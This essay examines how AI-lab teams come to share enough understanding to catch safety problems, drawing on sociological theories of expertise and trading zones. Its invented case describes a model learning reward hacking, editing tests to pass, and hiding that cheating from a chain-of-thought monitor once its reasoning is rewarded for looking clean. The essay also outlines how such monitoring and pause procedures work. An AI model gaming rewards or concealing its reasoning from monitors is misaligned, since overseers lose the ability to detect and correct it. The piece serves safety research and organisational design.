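# How safety specialists and model builders come to share enough understanding to catch problems

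## The groups in an AI lab and what each can see

AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that build large AI models and divide the work among specialists. Capabilities staff, or model builders, train the models. Alignment staff study whether a model does what its developers intend, and how to detect and correct failures. Security staff protect the computers on which the models run. Policy staff write and apply the lab's safety rules, publish its safety reports and deal with governments. Each group sees a different part of the system, and sometimes only a person who understands two of the parts can see a danger. Sociologists of science have studied how such groups cooperate, using ideas such as interactional expertise (fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work), trading zones (settings where groups work out a limited common language) and boundary objects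 (things that several groups use in different ways). The practical questions for AI labs are what lets one group recognise a risk in another's work, and how often a lack of understanding is the reason a risk is missed.

### How training works, and a four-line change

Models go through two broad stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Post-training then teaches it to hold a conversation or carry out a job, much of it through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, many times. A grader, which may be a simple program or another AI model, scores each attempt. That score is the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely.

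The score in this procedure may not measure what the engineers wanted. When it does not, the model may learn reward hacking, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines as finding ways to get high rewards "without actually achieving the intended outcome". For example, a model that earns points for passing tests might learn to edit the tests. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, so the model might also write that it is about to edit the tests. People and monitoring programs can read the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour.

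Suppose an engineer on a reinforcement learning team finds that a model's reasoning on coding tasks has become rambling and expensive. She changes the grader's settings so that it receives the reasoning along with the finished code and gives a few extra points for reasoning that is clear and on task. A colleague on her own team approves the four-line change. Everyone who looks at the charts over the next week sees an improvement, because the reasoning gets shorter, the coding scores hold steady, and the monitor that searches the reasoning for signs of cheating raises fewer alarms.

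An alignment researcher would have worried at once. The model now earns points for how its reasoning looks, so it may have learned to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning, which would also reduce the number of alarms. But the researcher works two teams away and has no reason to read changes to grader settings, so they never see this one.

Some AI companies know about this hazard. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, published companies' answers to its survey in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI all agreed that developers should be careful about applying training pressure to a model's reasoning, and OpenAI added that it had publicly urged others not to apply such pressure. But a company that holds this position may still employ engineers who have never heard the argument for it, or who have heard it but don't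 see that it applies when they want tidier text.

### What each group makes, watches and answers for

Anthropic's job advertisements describe in fair detail who does what. They state a team's goals, but readers have to infer from these how managers judge the people they hire.

Anthropic seeks people for its pretraining team to work on model architecture, algorithms, data processing and optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training). A second advertisement, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, sets the standard that the largest models must train "reliably, efficiently, and at scale". The team watches error curves, data quality and failing hardware. The base model it produces has no set task yet, so the team has little behaviour to look at. If the documents it chooses cause unwanted behaviour, other people will probably find it months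 later in other tests.

The reinforcement learning and post-training teams are closest to the invented engineer. They build environments, which are practice settings made up of a task, some tools and a way of scoring the result. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Universes* job is to design very realistic environments for long tasks, build evaluations that measure real ability, and get the environments into production model training. Anthropic's Code RL team builds coding tasks and their reward signals. Some of the material comes from outside vendors, and Anthropic also wants someone to manage them and assess the quality of their data and reward design. These teams therefore see the graders, the scores and the transcripts of individual attempts in more detail than anyone else.

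Their goals mostly concern capability. Anthropic's reinforcement learning organization has four: developing the science of long tasks and continual learning, increasing the amount and variety of data and environments, automating software engineering from end to end, and training the production model. One team works to make Claude, Anthropic's model, "the best virtual collaborator". Anthropic cites the autonomy and coding ability of two Claude models as achievements of its reinforcement learning teams.

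These teams also pay attention to safety. Anthropic says that they work closely with its alignment staff, and the person who manages the vendors must also improve the checks that catch reward hacking. Another Anthropic role includes building automated systems to detect it. But an engineer is likely to treat a reward hack as a defect in the task and repair it, while an alignment researcher may care more about what the model learned from the thousands of attempts before the repair. Incentives at OpenAI may also be changing. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, guidelines that OpenAI issued in September 2026 make the senior leader of a training run responsible for its safety argument and for the response to any incident, and this is to count in performance reviews.

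Alignment staff run experiments and write assessments. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists projects such as training models to get round the lab's own safety techniques, to see how well the techniques hold up, and assessing models before release. These assessments rely on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and the results go into a system card, the document a lab publishes about a new model. Some alignment staff study models already in use. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a method at OpenAI that finds misbehaviour from the way users respond to it. Alignment staff mostly observe behaviour, so they may find that a model's reasoning looks oddly clean without knowing that someone changed a grader three weeks earlier. Managers presumably judge them on what they discover and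 how well their assessments stand up.

The number of safety staff varies widely between labs. OpenAI has about 200, according to courtroom testimony reported in The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, and they work on guardrails, evaluations, investigations and the rules for model behaviour as well as alignment. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that it had three engineers on safety research and one on product safety, few enough that the alignment group may be a single person.

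Security staff build sandboxes, sealed-off environments where a model can run code without reaching anything else, and control access to networks and internal systems. Their success consists largely of preventing break-ins. They see connections, permissions and logs, so they are well placed to notice if a model probes a network it should not touch, but they can't tell from the logs whether training has rewarded the model for similar behavior.

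Policy staff work mainly from what the others tell them. Anthropic's *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy* is a job named after the company's rules for managing severe risks. It includes maintaining plans for security, alignment and safeguards with people from across the company. The manager in a related Anthropic post must keep evaluations, reports and board approvals on schedule as model launches become more frequent. Meeting the schedule and keeping public promises presumably matter most. Some of the group's work is for people outside the company. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law.

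Policy and alignment staff write safety cases and risk reports together, among other documents. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car-making. In *Safety cases at AISI*, the UK government's AI Security Institute applies the term to training as well as release. A risk report makes a weaker claim. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) chose the name for *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* because they were describing the level of risk as they saw it, not arguing that it fell below a level fixed in advance. OpenAI would like full safety cases before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats them as something to build towards.

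Readers outside the lab see even less. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes its risk reports with some details removed. Its example of a sensitive detail is its training methods, which are what the hypothetical engineer changed.

### Four steps from a signal to a decision

For a lab to catch a problem, someone has to notice a signal, such as an odd transcript or a metric that moves the wrong way. Someone, not always the same person, has to recognise what it means. Someone then has to escalate the concern, which means bringing it to a person with the authority to act, and that person has to act on it.

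The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026 follows these steps closely. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Paging all three teams makes it more likely that someone on the call understands the signal. Because pausing is the default, they can also stop the activity before anyone fully understands it.

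All this works for the events the system is designed to detect, such as unauthorized access, stolen data or attempts to defeat safeguards, but a change to a grader's settings isn't one of them. The engineer's change may also have made the model's reasoning less informative, and the investigators rely partly on that reasoning.

At OpenAI, slower concerns go through a separate process, set out in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Staff compile test results into a report on the model's capabilities, and an internal group of leaders reviews it and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Any employee can raise a concern about a breach of the framework. But the process is based on thresholds of dangerous capability, so it is unlikely to catch a change that leaves the coding scores the same.

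Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. Suppose people notice 90% of dangerous signals, recognise 40% of those they notice, get 70% of the recognised ones to someone with authority, and that this person acts on 80%. The lab then catches

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.20

or about one problem in five. Raise recognition from 0.4 to 0.8, leave the rest alone, and the figure doubles to about 0.40. Perfect noticing would bring it only to 0.22. Even perfect escalation and perfect action together would give 0.36.

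The example favors working on recognition because it makes recognition the weakest step. Perfecting a step that succeeds with probability *p* multiplies the total by 1/*p*, so the weakest step always has the most room for improvement. If the two values were swapped, so that recognition was 0.8 and action 0.4, the total would still be 0.20, but perfect recognition would raise it only to 0.25, while doubling the chance of action would raise it to 0.40. Where a real lab should put its effort depends on which step is weak in that lab.

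The steps are not independent, either. Multiplying the figures is valid as long as each one describes only the cases that got through the step before, but it is doubtful that improving one step would leave the others unchanged. Someone who understands a danger well can probably explain it better to a manager, and if that raised the chance of escalation from 0.7 to 0.8, the total would be 0.46 instead of 0.40. But people who recognise more dangers may also raise more false alarms, which may make managers less ready to act on later warnings. If the chance of action fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the total would be 0.25 and most of the gain would be lost.

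Shared understanding mainly affects the second step, and incentives mainly affect the last two, where acting may mean delaying a launch. Both also affect noticing. A researcher who understands training knows where to look, and incentives matter because monitoring costs money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

### Two explanations of a missed problem

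When a lab misses a problem, the people who saw the signal may not have understood it. Alternatively, someone may have understood it well enough but either lacked the authority to stop the work or had reasons not to.

Bowman and colleagues had time, access and a mandate to look for danger, yet they report that they substantially revised their threat models (accounts of how harm could come about) as they drafted their assessment and worked with two review teams. The work also supported changes to training meant to make the model's reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. This suggests that people with good intentions can still lack understanding, although it does not show that anyone had missed a specific danger.

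Jan Leike, who had run OpenAI's team on long-term AI risk, wrote on resigning in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", The Verge reported. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came near agreed danger lines. These are evidence about priorities and pressure, but they don't establish that pressure caused any particular problem to be missed. OpenAI does have a four-person panel that can halt a release, according to Fortune (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with the company's nonprofit oversight, reports that the panel's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it formally asked for delays twice.

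It matters which explanation is right because each calls for a different remedy, and a remedy for one problem may worsen the other. In 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. In a memo quoted by WIRED, Chen wrote that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had shortened. Soon afterwards OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team, which had assessed the most severe risks, and spread the work among other groups, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Placing safety specialists among the model builders is a sensible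 response if the main problem is poor understanding. But if the problem is will or authority, the same move could leave the people most likely to object reporting to someone who also has models to deliver.

From outside, a lack of understanding can be hard to tell apart from a lack of will or authority. The engineer in the invented example did not understand what she had done. If she had read the warnings about training on a model's reasoning but had a launch on Friday, the four lines of code and the charts would have been the same. Haste can also cause ignorance, since people with a deadline have less time to ask the researcher two teams away. A record of who knew what, and when, would separate the explanations. It would point to will or authority if nobody acted on a correct written warning, and to understanding if several competent people examined a signal and none of them could name it.

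## Theories of how specialists with different training understand each other

The engineer who changed the grader could see the danger without becoming an alignment researcher, as long as she knew one argument and noticed that it applied to four lines of her own code. Sociologists and historians of science have long asked how much one group of specialists has to know about another's work. Some hold that somebody must learn to talk like a member of the other group. Others have found groups getting by with a small common language, or with well-designed records and hardly any common language. Most of this research is about how people cooperate rather than how they catch each other's mistakes, and two teams can cooperate smoothly while both miss a danger.

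### Interactional expertise

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, distinguished three levels of expertise in a field, using sociologists who study science as their example. A sociologist starts with no expertise, which is too little even to do the study. After enough time among the scientists, the sociologist gains interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with them and analyse what they do. The third level, contributory expertise, is enough to contribute to the science itself, and visiting sociologists rarely reach it.

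Collins and Evans applied their scheme to a well-known failure. After fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in northern England, government scientists had to work out how farmers should manage their sheep. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the farmers knew a great deal about how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills, and that the scientists were reluctant to take their advice. In Collins and Evans's terms, both groups had contributory expertise, but in different things. To combine it, only one group needed interactional expertise in the other's field, but that group also had to take responsibility for combining the two. In Cumbria, this was the scientists. Because the scientists would not learn from the farmers, Collins and Evans suggest that the farmers might have done better with a go-between, such as a Greenpeace scientist, who could put their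 case in terms familiar to the officials.

By this reasoning, the engineer and the alignment researcher don't both need to study each other's work. But whoever does also needs the opportunity to combine what the two of them know. An alignment researcher who understands graders perfectly still can't help if nobody shows them the changes.

In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argue that people gain interactional expertise, or fluency in a field, by talking with its members for a long time, not by reading. The members know much that they have not written down, such as which publications to take seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking his early claims to have seen gravitational waves (faint ripples in space and time) with bursts of gamma rays. An outsider would have taken it for an ordinary scientific paper. Specialists in the field ignored it,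 and a person with interactional expertise would have known this without being told. Similarly, a policy analyst who has read everything on monitoring a model's reasoning may not know which of the results the people who train models believe.

Collins began spending time with gravitational-wave physicists in the mid-1990s, and by the end of the decade he was talking physics with them. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. The team had learned about noise, the disturbances that can hide a signal, largely from a 40-metre prototype. Bob Spero, a disaffected scientist on the project, thought more fundamental research should come first, and Collins argued Spero's case. Barish answered that the prototype had already brought noise down to the level the big detectors needed. Arms a hundred times longer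 would supply the rest of the sensitivity, he said, so no unknown source of noise could stand in the way.

Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, which the big detectors would need to get enough light. It had not. Barish said that "of course" some noise could depend on power recycling, but he insisted that this would be technical noise, which is tedious to remove but not fundamental.

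Collins could not have built either machine, yet he had identified a result from a small system that might not carry over to a large one. A safety specialist in an AI lab would often want to ask whether a result will carry over in this way. Collins also conceded that nothing depended on his opinion. Barish had to take responsibility for the judgement, and Collins thought this was right in a specialised science. He was less sure about sciences that affect the public. If gravitational waves could cause cancer, he suggested, the views of people with interactional expertise might deserve more weight, since they might press the scientists on uncertainties that the scientists had come to accept.

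#### Can talk carry tacit knowledge?

Critics doubt that anyone can fully understand a practice without taking part in it. Collins and Evans reply that a community needs its practices in order to have a language for them, but one person can learn that language from the others without taking part. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) argues that a language also depends on the bodies of the people who speak it, though someone with a different body can still learn it. For example, a lion cub that was able to speak and grew up among people could learn to talk about chairs as they do, even though its knees bend the wrong way for sitting.

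Collins and Evans propose, in their strong interactional hypothesis, that a person who has learned only the language of a field could in principle do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. Their first evidence was Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as almost totally disabled from birth yet completely fluent in speech. Collins later passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in an imitation game, a test in which judges compare written answers.

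The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Evan Selinger objected that Madeleine did have a body, with a sense of front and back, so her case does not show that language is enough. Another critic, Ribeiro, presented findings that people with deeper practical immersion in a field understand it better. Collins and Evans answer that such people also hear more of the field's talk, so the findings can't separate the two influences. This is a fair reply, but it shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute. A failure counts against it only if the person had every chance to learn the language, and a success counts for it only if the person learned from language alone. Collins and Evans admit that both situations are rare, and they now think the hypothesis needs changing to allow for some conditions that affect the brain early in life.

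An AI lab can rely on a much weaker claim than the strong hypothesis, because many alignment staff train models themselves, unlike a sociologist who has never touched a detector. The lab only needs it to be true that a long period of talk can equip someone to ask a question like the one about power recycling. The argument with Barish shows that it can, but Collins had by then spent about five years in the field, and one gifted fieldworker's success is weak evidence of what an ordinary employee would achieve.

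Scholars also disagree about who has interactional expertise. Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) want a broader concept that would help more outsiders contribute to science. In *On interactional expertise* (2004), Selinger and Mix had already objected that Collins weakened the idea by putting activists, sociologists, journalists and some administrators on the same footing. Collins and Evans favour a strict definition. They cite parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism, and who cared intensely and had read a lot but had not spent time among the researchers and could not tell a credible paper from a cranky one. In *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2014) defended the role of tacit knowledge against another critic, Goddiksen, who in Collins and Evans's view had confused classroom learning with immersion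 in research. If Collins and Evans are right, a course on alignment gives a lab's engineers useful knowledge but not interactional expertise.

Collins and Evans add that this expertise is parasitic, meaning that a person who speaks a field's language without practising it has to keep talking to those who do to stay fluent. Training methods change quickly in AI labs, so a translator who moved to a policy job two years ago may confidently describe a procedure that nobody uses any more.

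### Trading zones

Peter Galison, a historian of physics, wanted to explain how physicists manage to talk to each other. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists on either side of a scientific revolution work with concepts that do not translate fully into one another. Galison thought that physics was also divided at any given moment among theorists, experimenters and instrument makers, who had their own journals and standards of proof. This made it harder to explain how these groups worked together, as they plainly did. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison (2010) recalls that he found an explanation in linguists' research on how peoples with different languages trade in border regions.

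Contact of this kind can produce a jargon, a handful of words for particular purposes. If the contact continues, the jargon may grow into a pidgin, which has simple, regular grammar and covers a wider range of subjects. A creole is a full language, rich enough for poetry and for discussing language itself. Galison learned much of this from Tom Dutton's history of Police Motu, a hybrid language of Papua New Guinea that expanded until people used it for radio programmes and everyday life. He saw the same growth where biologists and chemists slowly built a language that borrowed from both fields and was subordinate to neither.

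His best-known case is radar in the Second World War. American radio engineers needed physicists' help to design effective microwave circuits, and the physicists needed the engineers' experience to build the apparatus. They worked together using equivalent circuits. To make one, an engineer replaces a complicated component on paper with a simpler circuit that gives the same output for the same input, ignoring internal details that do not affect the output. Physicists could express these circuits in the terms of field theory, engineers could see them as additions to their radio toolkit, and both could use them to decide what to build. The theorist Julian Schwinger, whose wartime job was to produce equivalent circuits for microwave devices, learned to calculate this way. After the war he applied the method to particle collisions, leaving out whatever did not affect the final state, and it became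 the basis of his approach to getting finite predictions out of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and matter.

People can cooperate while disagreeing about what they are doing because a trade requires little agreement. Galison imagines someone swapping a salt shaker for a statuette. One party may regard the statuette as sacred, while the other may just like the look of it. They only have to agree that the two objects can be exchanged. Similarly, a reinforcement learning team might give alignment researchers a coding environment because it wants help finding bugs, and the researchers might take it because they want to study deception. The arrangement can work even if the team thinks worries about deception are overblown.

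Galison also describes a trading zone that consisted of a single number. Mathematicians had struggled for decades to count the curves of various kinds that fit on a certain surface. Around 1990, two Norwegian mathematicians used a computer to count the third-degree curves and got 2,682,549,425. A group of physicists working on string theory got 317,206,375, using methods the mathematicians couldn't understand. The Norwegians then found an error in their program, corrected it, and got the physicists' number.

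In this case, the two groups independently calculated the same quantity and got conflicting results, one of which was wrong. The conflict revealed a problem before either group understood the other's reasoning. An AI lab could arrange a similar check. In the invented example, the monitor that reads the model's reasoning raised fewer alarms after the engineer's change. If another team had been estimating the rate of cheating from the finished code alone, and its estimate had not changed, the mismatch would have given people a reason to investigate, although it would not have identified the grader as the cause.

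The simplicity of a trade is also its weakness, because two groups that agree on what to leave out may well leave out the part that matters. An equivalent circuit is safe to use because the details it omits don't affect the output. The coding score that a reinforcement learning team passes to its colleagues is also a simplification, but in the invented example it omits the fact that the grader had been reading the model's reasoning.

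Some critics have said that the word "trade" suggests a bargain between equals and hides differences in power. Galison replies that the radar physicists had far more prestige than the engineers and controlled the programme, but the engineers' way of calculating still changed the physicists' most abstract theory. He suspects that in such cases the weaker group often contributes methods and the stronger group contributes terms, though he doesn't claim this is universal. He also says that war drove the exchange, since Britain was under bombardment and the Allies needed working radar. In an AI lab, a launch date may bring the groups together, which gives them a reason to agree quickly even if no one has checked what the agreement leaves out.

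### Boundary objects

In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) concluded that people can produce sound science together without consensus. They studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, which opened in 1908 with money from Annie Alexander, a keen amateur naturalist and heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to show how changing environments drive natural selection, so he needed a great deal of detail about which animals lived where. Alexander wanted a record of Californian wildlife before it vanished. The amateur collectors shared her concern and also enjoyed the camping. The university wanted prestige, and the trappers wanted to be paid.

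Grinnell's methods are part of their explanation. He gave the collectors exact instructions for preserving and labelling an animal and for recording its habitat and the time of capture. The instructions covered how to do the work, with little about why, so a collector with no interest in evolutionary theory could follow them. They had to be strict enough to make the specimens useful and simple enough not to spoil the collectors' camping trip. Not everyone complied. Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to persuade a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull.

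The other part is the boundary object. Star and Griesemer define it as something "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" of each group and yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". Its structure is loose when the groups use it together and tighter when one group uses it for its own work. They found four types at the museum, and did not think the list complete:

- A repository is an ordered, indexed collection, such as the museum itself. People take what they need from it without having to settle their different purposes.
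- An ideal type is a description vague enough to fit many cases. The concept of a species matches no single specimen exactly, but amateurs and professionals could both use it.
- Coincident boundaries enclose different contents within the same outline. The collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, and the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but everyone agreed on where California was.
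- A standardised form, like the one that collectors filled in for each animal, carries the same information unchanged from one place to another.

A boundary object works when it meets each group's need for information and people have followed the methods that make it reliable. For example, Grinnell could not use a dead bird without a label, even if its collector admired it.

A standardised form could have caught the engineer's mistake if it required everyone who changes a grader to list what the grader receives as input. The engineer would have written "finished code, model's reasoning" without knowing why anyone would ask, and an alignment researcher reading the week's forms would have noticed the second item and called the engineer. Neither would have had to learn the other's field. But Grinnell could design a good form because he knew what he wanted to find out. Here, someone who already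 understood both the hazard and how graders work would have to think of putting that question on the form, and the question would not help with a hazard that nobody had yet thought of.

#### Overuse, and documents that are still in dispute

The term "boundary object" became very popular, and in 2010 Star complained that people were applying it to anything open to more than one interpretation, as Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*. By that standard almost every document in a company is a boundary object, so calling a document one doesn't explain whether its readers can work together.

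Lee (2007), in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, found a deeper problem with Star and Griesemer's account, which gives little space to the quarrels through which people arrive at a standard. The museum's archives held the papers of its managers but much less from the collectors and trappers, as Star and Griesemer acknowledged. As a result, boundary objects came to look like things that pass smoothly between groups because the standards already exist. To learn what people use before standards exist, Lee spent more than two hundred hours with a museum team that was designing a travelling exhibition about dogs. The team's educators, exhibit designers, builders and scientific curators had no settled way of working together.

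She calls the things they used boundary negotiating artifacts, and describes five kinds. Self-explanation artifacts are private notes and sketches that help someone think. Inclusion artifacts are used to propose an idea to other groups. One designer sketched a theatre about dogs in myth and legend, and the overworked educators discouraged him from showing it to the curators because they feared the curators would insist on it. He showed it to the curators anyway, and they insisted on it. Compilation artifacts bring groups into agreement for long enough to pass on something specific. A designer and an educator made a table telling the graphic artists which picture went with which label, but still had to explain in person how to read it. Structuring artifacts set out how the whole project should go, so people fight over them. The curators wrote a long narrative that they considered the plan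 of the exhibition. The educators treated it as raw material and cut it heavily, and one curator was stunned to find whole concepts gone. Borrowing artifacts are things that one group takes from another and uses in ways their makers did not expect.

Lee places these artifacts and boundary objects on a range from unfamiliar work to routine work. Much AI safety paperwork is new, so it probably sits near the unfamiliar end. When a lab first drafts a form for grader changes, the teams may well argue about what belongs on it, and they may learn more from the argument than from the finished form. Landa-Oregi and colleagues have designed a tool of this kind for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. They left its qualitative evaluation to later work, so it is not yet evidence that such tools improve understanding.

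### Cooperation, coercion and what becomes of the groups

These theories overlap, and in *Trading zones revisited*, Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017) fit them into a scheme they first published in 2007. They use "trading zone" for any dealings in which groups have trouble translating each other's ideas, whether or not a new language results. They sort trading zones by whether the groups cooperate willingly or under coercion, and by whether their cultures end up alike or remain different. *Conceptual development in interdisciplinary research* names the four resulting cases.

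| | Cultures end up alike | Cultures remain different |
|---|---|---|
| **Willing cooperation** | Inter-language: the groups develop a creole, as in biochemistry | Fractionated: the groups share boundary objects, or some members have interactional expertise |
| **Coercion** | Subversive: one group's language overwhelms the other's | Enforced: people supply work whose purpose only an elite understands |

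Interactional expertise and boundary objects belong in the same category because in both cases the groups stay distinct and share only a fraction of their ways of life. Groups linked by interactional expertise share a language, while those linked by a boundary object share a thing. Galison's creoles belong in a separate category because the groups that develop them are merging.

In 2017, Collins and colleagues added that a group can send an ambassador to live among the others and come back able to explain how they think. They had previously assumed that every member of a group would learn the other's language. For example, in 2016 a gravitational-wave physicist emailed colleagues to say that their partners in astronomy would rather receive too many alerts than too few. A referred expert instead learns a trade in one group and then joins the other permanently. In an AI lab, the ambassador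 might be an engineer who spends six months with the alignment team, and the referred expert might be an alignment researcher who takes a job in reinforcement learning.

They also class buying a finished product from outside as a form of coercion, though they grant that paying for a service is far less brutal than their model case, the galley slave who pulls an oar without knowing that he is moving a ship. They learned the limits of buying from outside when they hired a software firm to build a program for their experiments. They expected the firm to adapt as it came to understand the research, but it built what the contract specified and charged extra for anything else, so they eventually hired a programmer into the team. AI labs that buy training environments from vendors could have the same problem. A vendor who delivers exactly the coding tasks in the contract has little reason to mention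 that a model could pass them by editing the tests.

Groups can also move from one category to another. Once physicists had detected gravitational waves, their field began to merge with astronomy, and the two groups had less and less to translate. When a lab puts safety and research under one manager, as OpenAI did in 2026, the staff may likewise grow into a single culture. The organisation chart can't show whether that is a merger of equals or the subversive case, in which one side's language has replaced the other's. Whose tests and terms the staff still use a year later would be better evidence.

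### Differences of vocabulary, meaning and interest

In this scheme, coercion is a condition under which groups meet. Paul Carlile, a management scholar who did fieldwork among people developing a product, looked more closely at the boundaries between groups. He distinguished syntactic, semantic and pragmatic boundaries, which correspond roughly to differences in vocabulary, meaning and interests.

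At a boundary of vocabulary, people don't know each other's terms. The engineer talks about "grader context" and the researcher about "optimisation pressure on the chain of thought", and neither realises that they are discussing the same four lines. A glossary or any other shared list of terms solves this, because once the words match, nothing else stops them from sharing information.

A boundary of meaning remains when both sides use the same word but draw different conclusions from it. On seeing a reward hack, for instance, the engineer thinks of repairing the task, while the researcher thinks of what the model has already learned. A glossary can't help, since they already agree on the definition. It may do harm, because people who see that their terms match may stop asking questions. They need to work through cases together until each can tell what the other would do next and why. This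 ability is much of what Collins and Evans mean by interactional expertise.

At a boundary of interest, both sides may understand the problem fully but have conflicting interests. The engineer now accepts that rewarding tidy reasoning is risky. But if she removes the reward, the reasoning becomes long and expensive again, the team may miss its deadline, and a month of tuning is wasted. Carlile argues that people have invested in what they know and do, so a change that helps one group can cause losses for another. Further explanation will not remove those losses. Either the groups bargain, perhaps exchanging the change for extra computing or a later deadline, or someone with authority over both decides who will take the loss.

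The boundaries build on one another, since people can't bargain sensibly over a risk that they describe or understand differently. Carlile also argued that novelty makes the boundaries harder to cross. A shared vocabulary that was adequate for last year's product may not convey what is new about this year's, and in AI labs much is new each year. His distinction also fits the two explanations of a missed problem. Differences of vocabulary and meaning are failures of understanding, while a difference of interest is a matter of will and authority. A lab that mistakes a difference of interest for a failure of understanding may hold workshops that don't help, because the participants already understand each other but want different things.

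### What each theory predicts for a lab

If Collins and Evans are right, a lab needs translators, meaning staff who have spent a long time talking with another group and are still in touch with it. Problems should be caught mostly where these people are involved, and less often after they leave. Courses and reading lists should make much less difference. It would count against the theory if employees with a good checklist but no such contact recognised as many dangers in other people's work as the translators did. It would count against the strong hypothesis in particular, and in favour of its critics, if only people who had trained large models themselves ever spotted a danger in training, however much others had talked with them.

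If Galison is right, messages between teams should show a working language of short local terms with narrower meanings than they have in either field, used for a few tasks at first and then for more. Teams that share such terms should be able to coordinate even while they disagree about how serious the risks are. Long and successful cooperation without such a language would be evidence against his theory, as would cooperation that collapsed whenever the teams disagreed about its purpose. Showing that the language helps teams catch problems would take more specific evidence, because they might use it to work faster without noticing any more of each other's mistakes.

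Star and Griesemer's work implies that good shared documents can provide much of the understanding specialists need to catch problems. Someone who reads a form recording a grader change should sometimes be able to report a problem without having met the engineer who made the change. It would weaken this view if the right people read a complete and accurate form, missed the danger, and understood it only when somebody explained it to them in person. A defender could always reply that the form was badly designed, so a fair test would require the lab to decide what a good form contains before anyone knew which problems it had missed.

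Carlile's distinction implies that all three remedies will stop working once the engineer and the researcher can each state the other's case accurately but still want different things. At that point, a bargain or an order should change the outcome, but another translator, a better term or a longer form should not. He would be wrong about this if explanations regularly persuaded teams to accept delays and extra costs without a bargain or an order.

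## Experiments on passing as an expert, pooling knowledge and sharing responsibility

Collins and Evans's theory implies that someone who has only talked with specialists can answer questions as they do. The two sociologists tested this with the imitation game, a parlour game in which a judge asks two hidden people written questions. One belongs to the judge's own group and answers honestly, the other pretends to belong, and the judge has to work out which is which. Alan Turing based his test of machine intelligence on a version in which men and women pretended to be each other.

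Researchers can score the game with an identification ratio:

(right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all trials

Judges may say they can't tell, and those trials count only in the total. If 20 judges make 13 right guesses and 3 wrong ones, and 4 can't decide, the ratio is (13 − 3)/20 = 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the judges caught the pretender every time, and a ratio near 0 means they did no better than chance.

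Collins and Evans began in 2004 with colour blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it. Colour-blind people spend their lives among people who talk about colour, but someone without perfect pitch has usually spent little time with people who have it. If passing depends on exposure to such talk, colour-blind people should be able to pass as people with normal colour vision, and people without perfect pitch should get caught pretending to have it. Both predictions held. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) reported that judges could not pick out the colour-blind speaker from a conversation about colour. Judges with perfect pitch could usually spot the pretenders.

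Games with blind people were similarly lopsided, with blind players passing as sighted more easily than sighted players passed as blind. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) note that this study is hard to analyse because some people played several roles, so they could carry knowledge from one round to another, and because judges wrote their own questions, so some pretenders faced harder ones. In their own version, eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a street, once honestly and once pretending, and a separate set of judges assessed each account on its own. They also found evidence that people can pick up a group's tacit knowledge by immersion.

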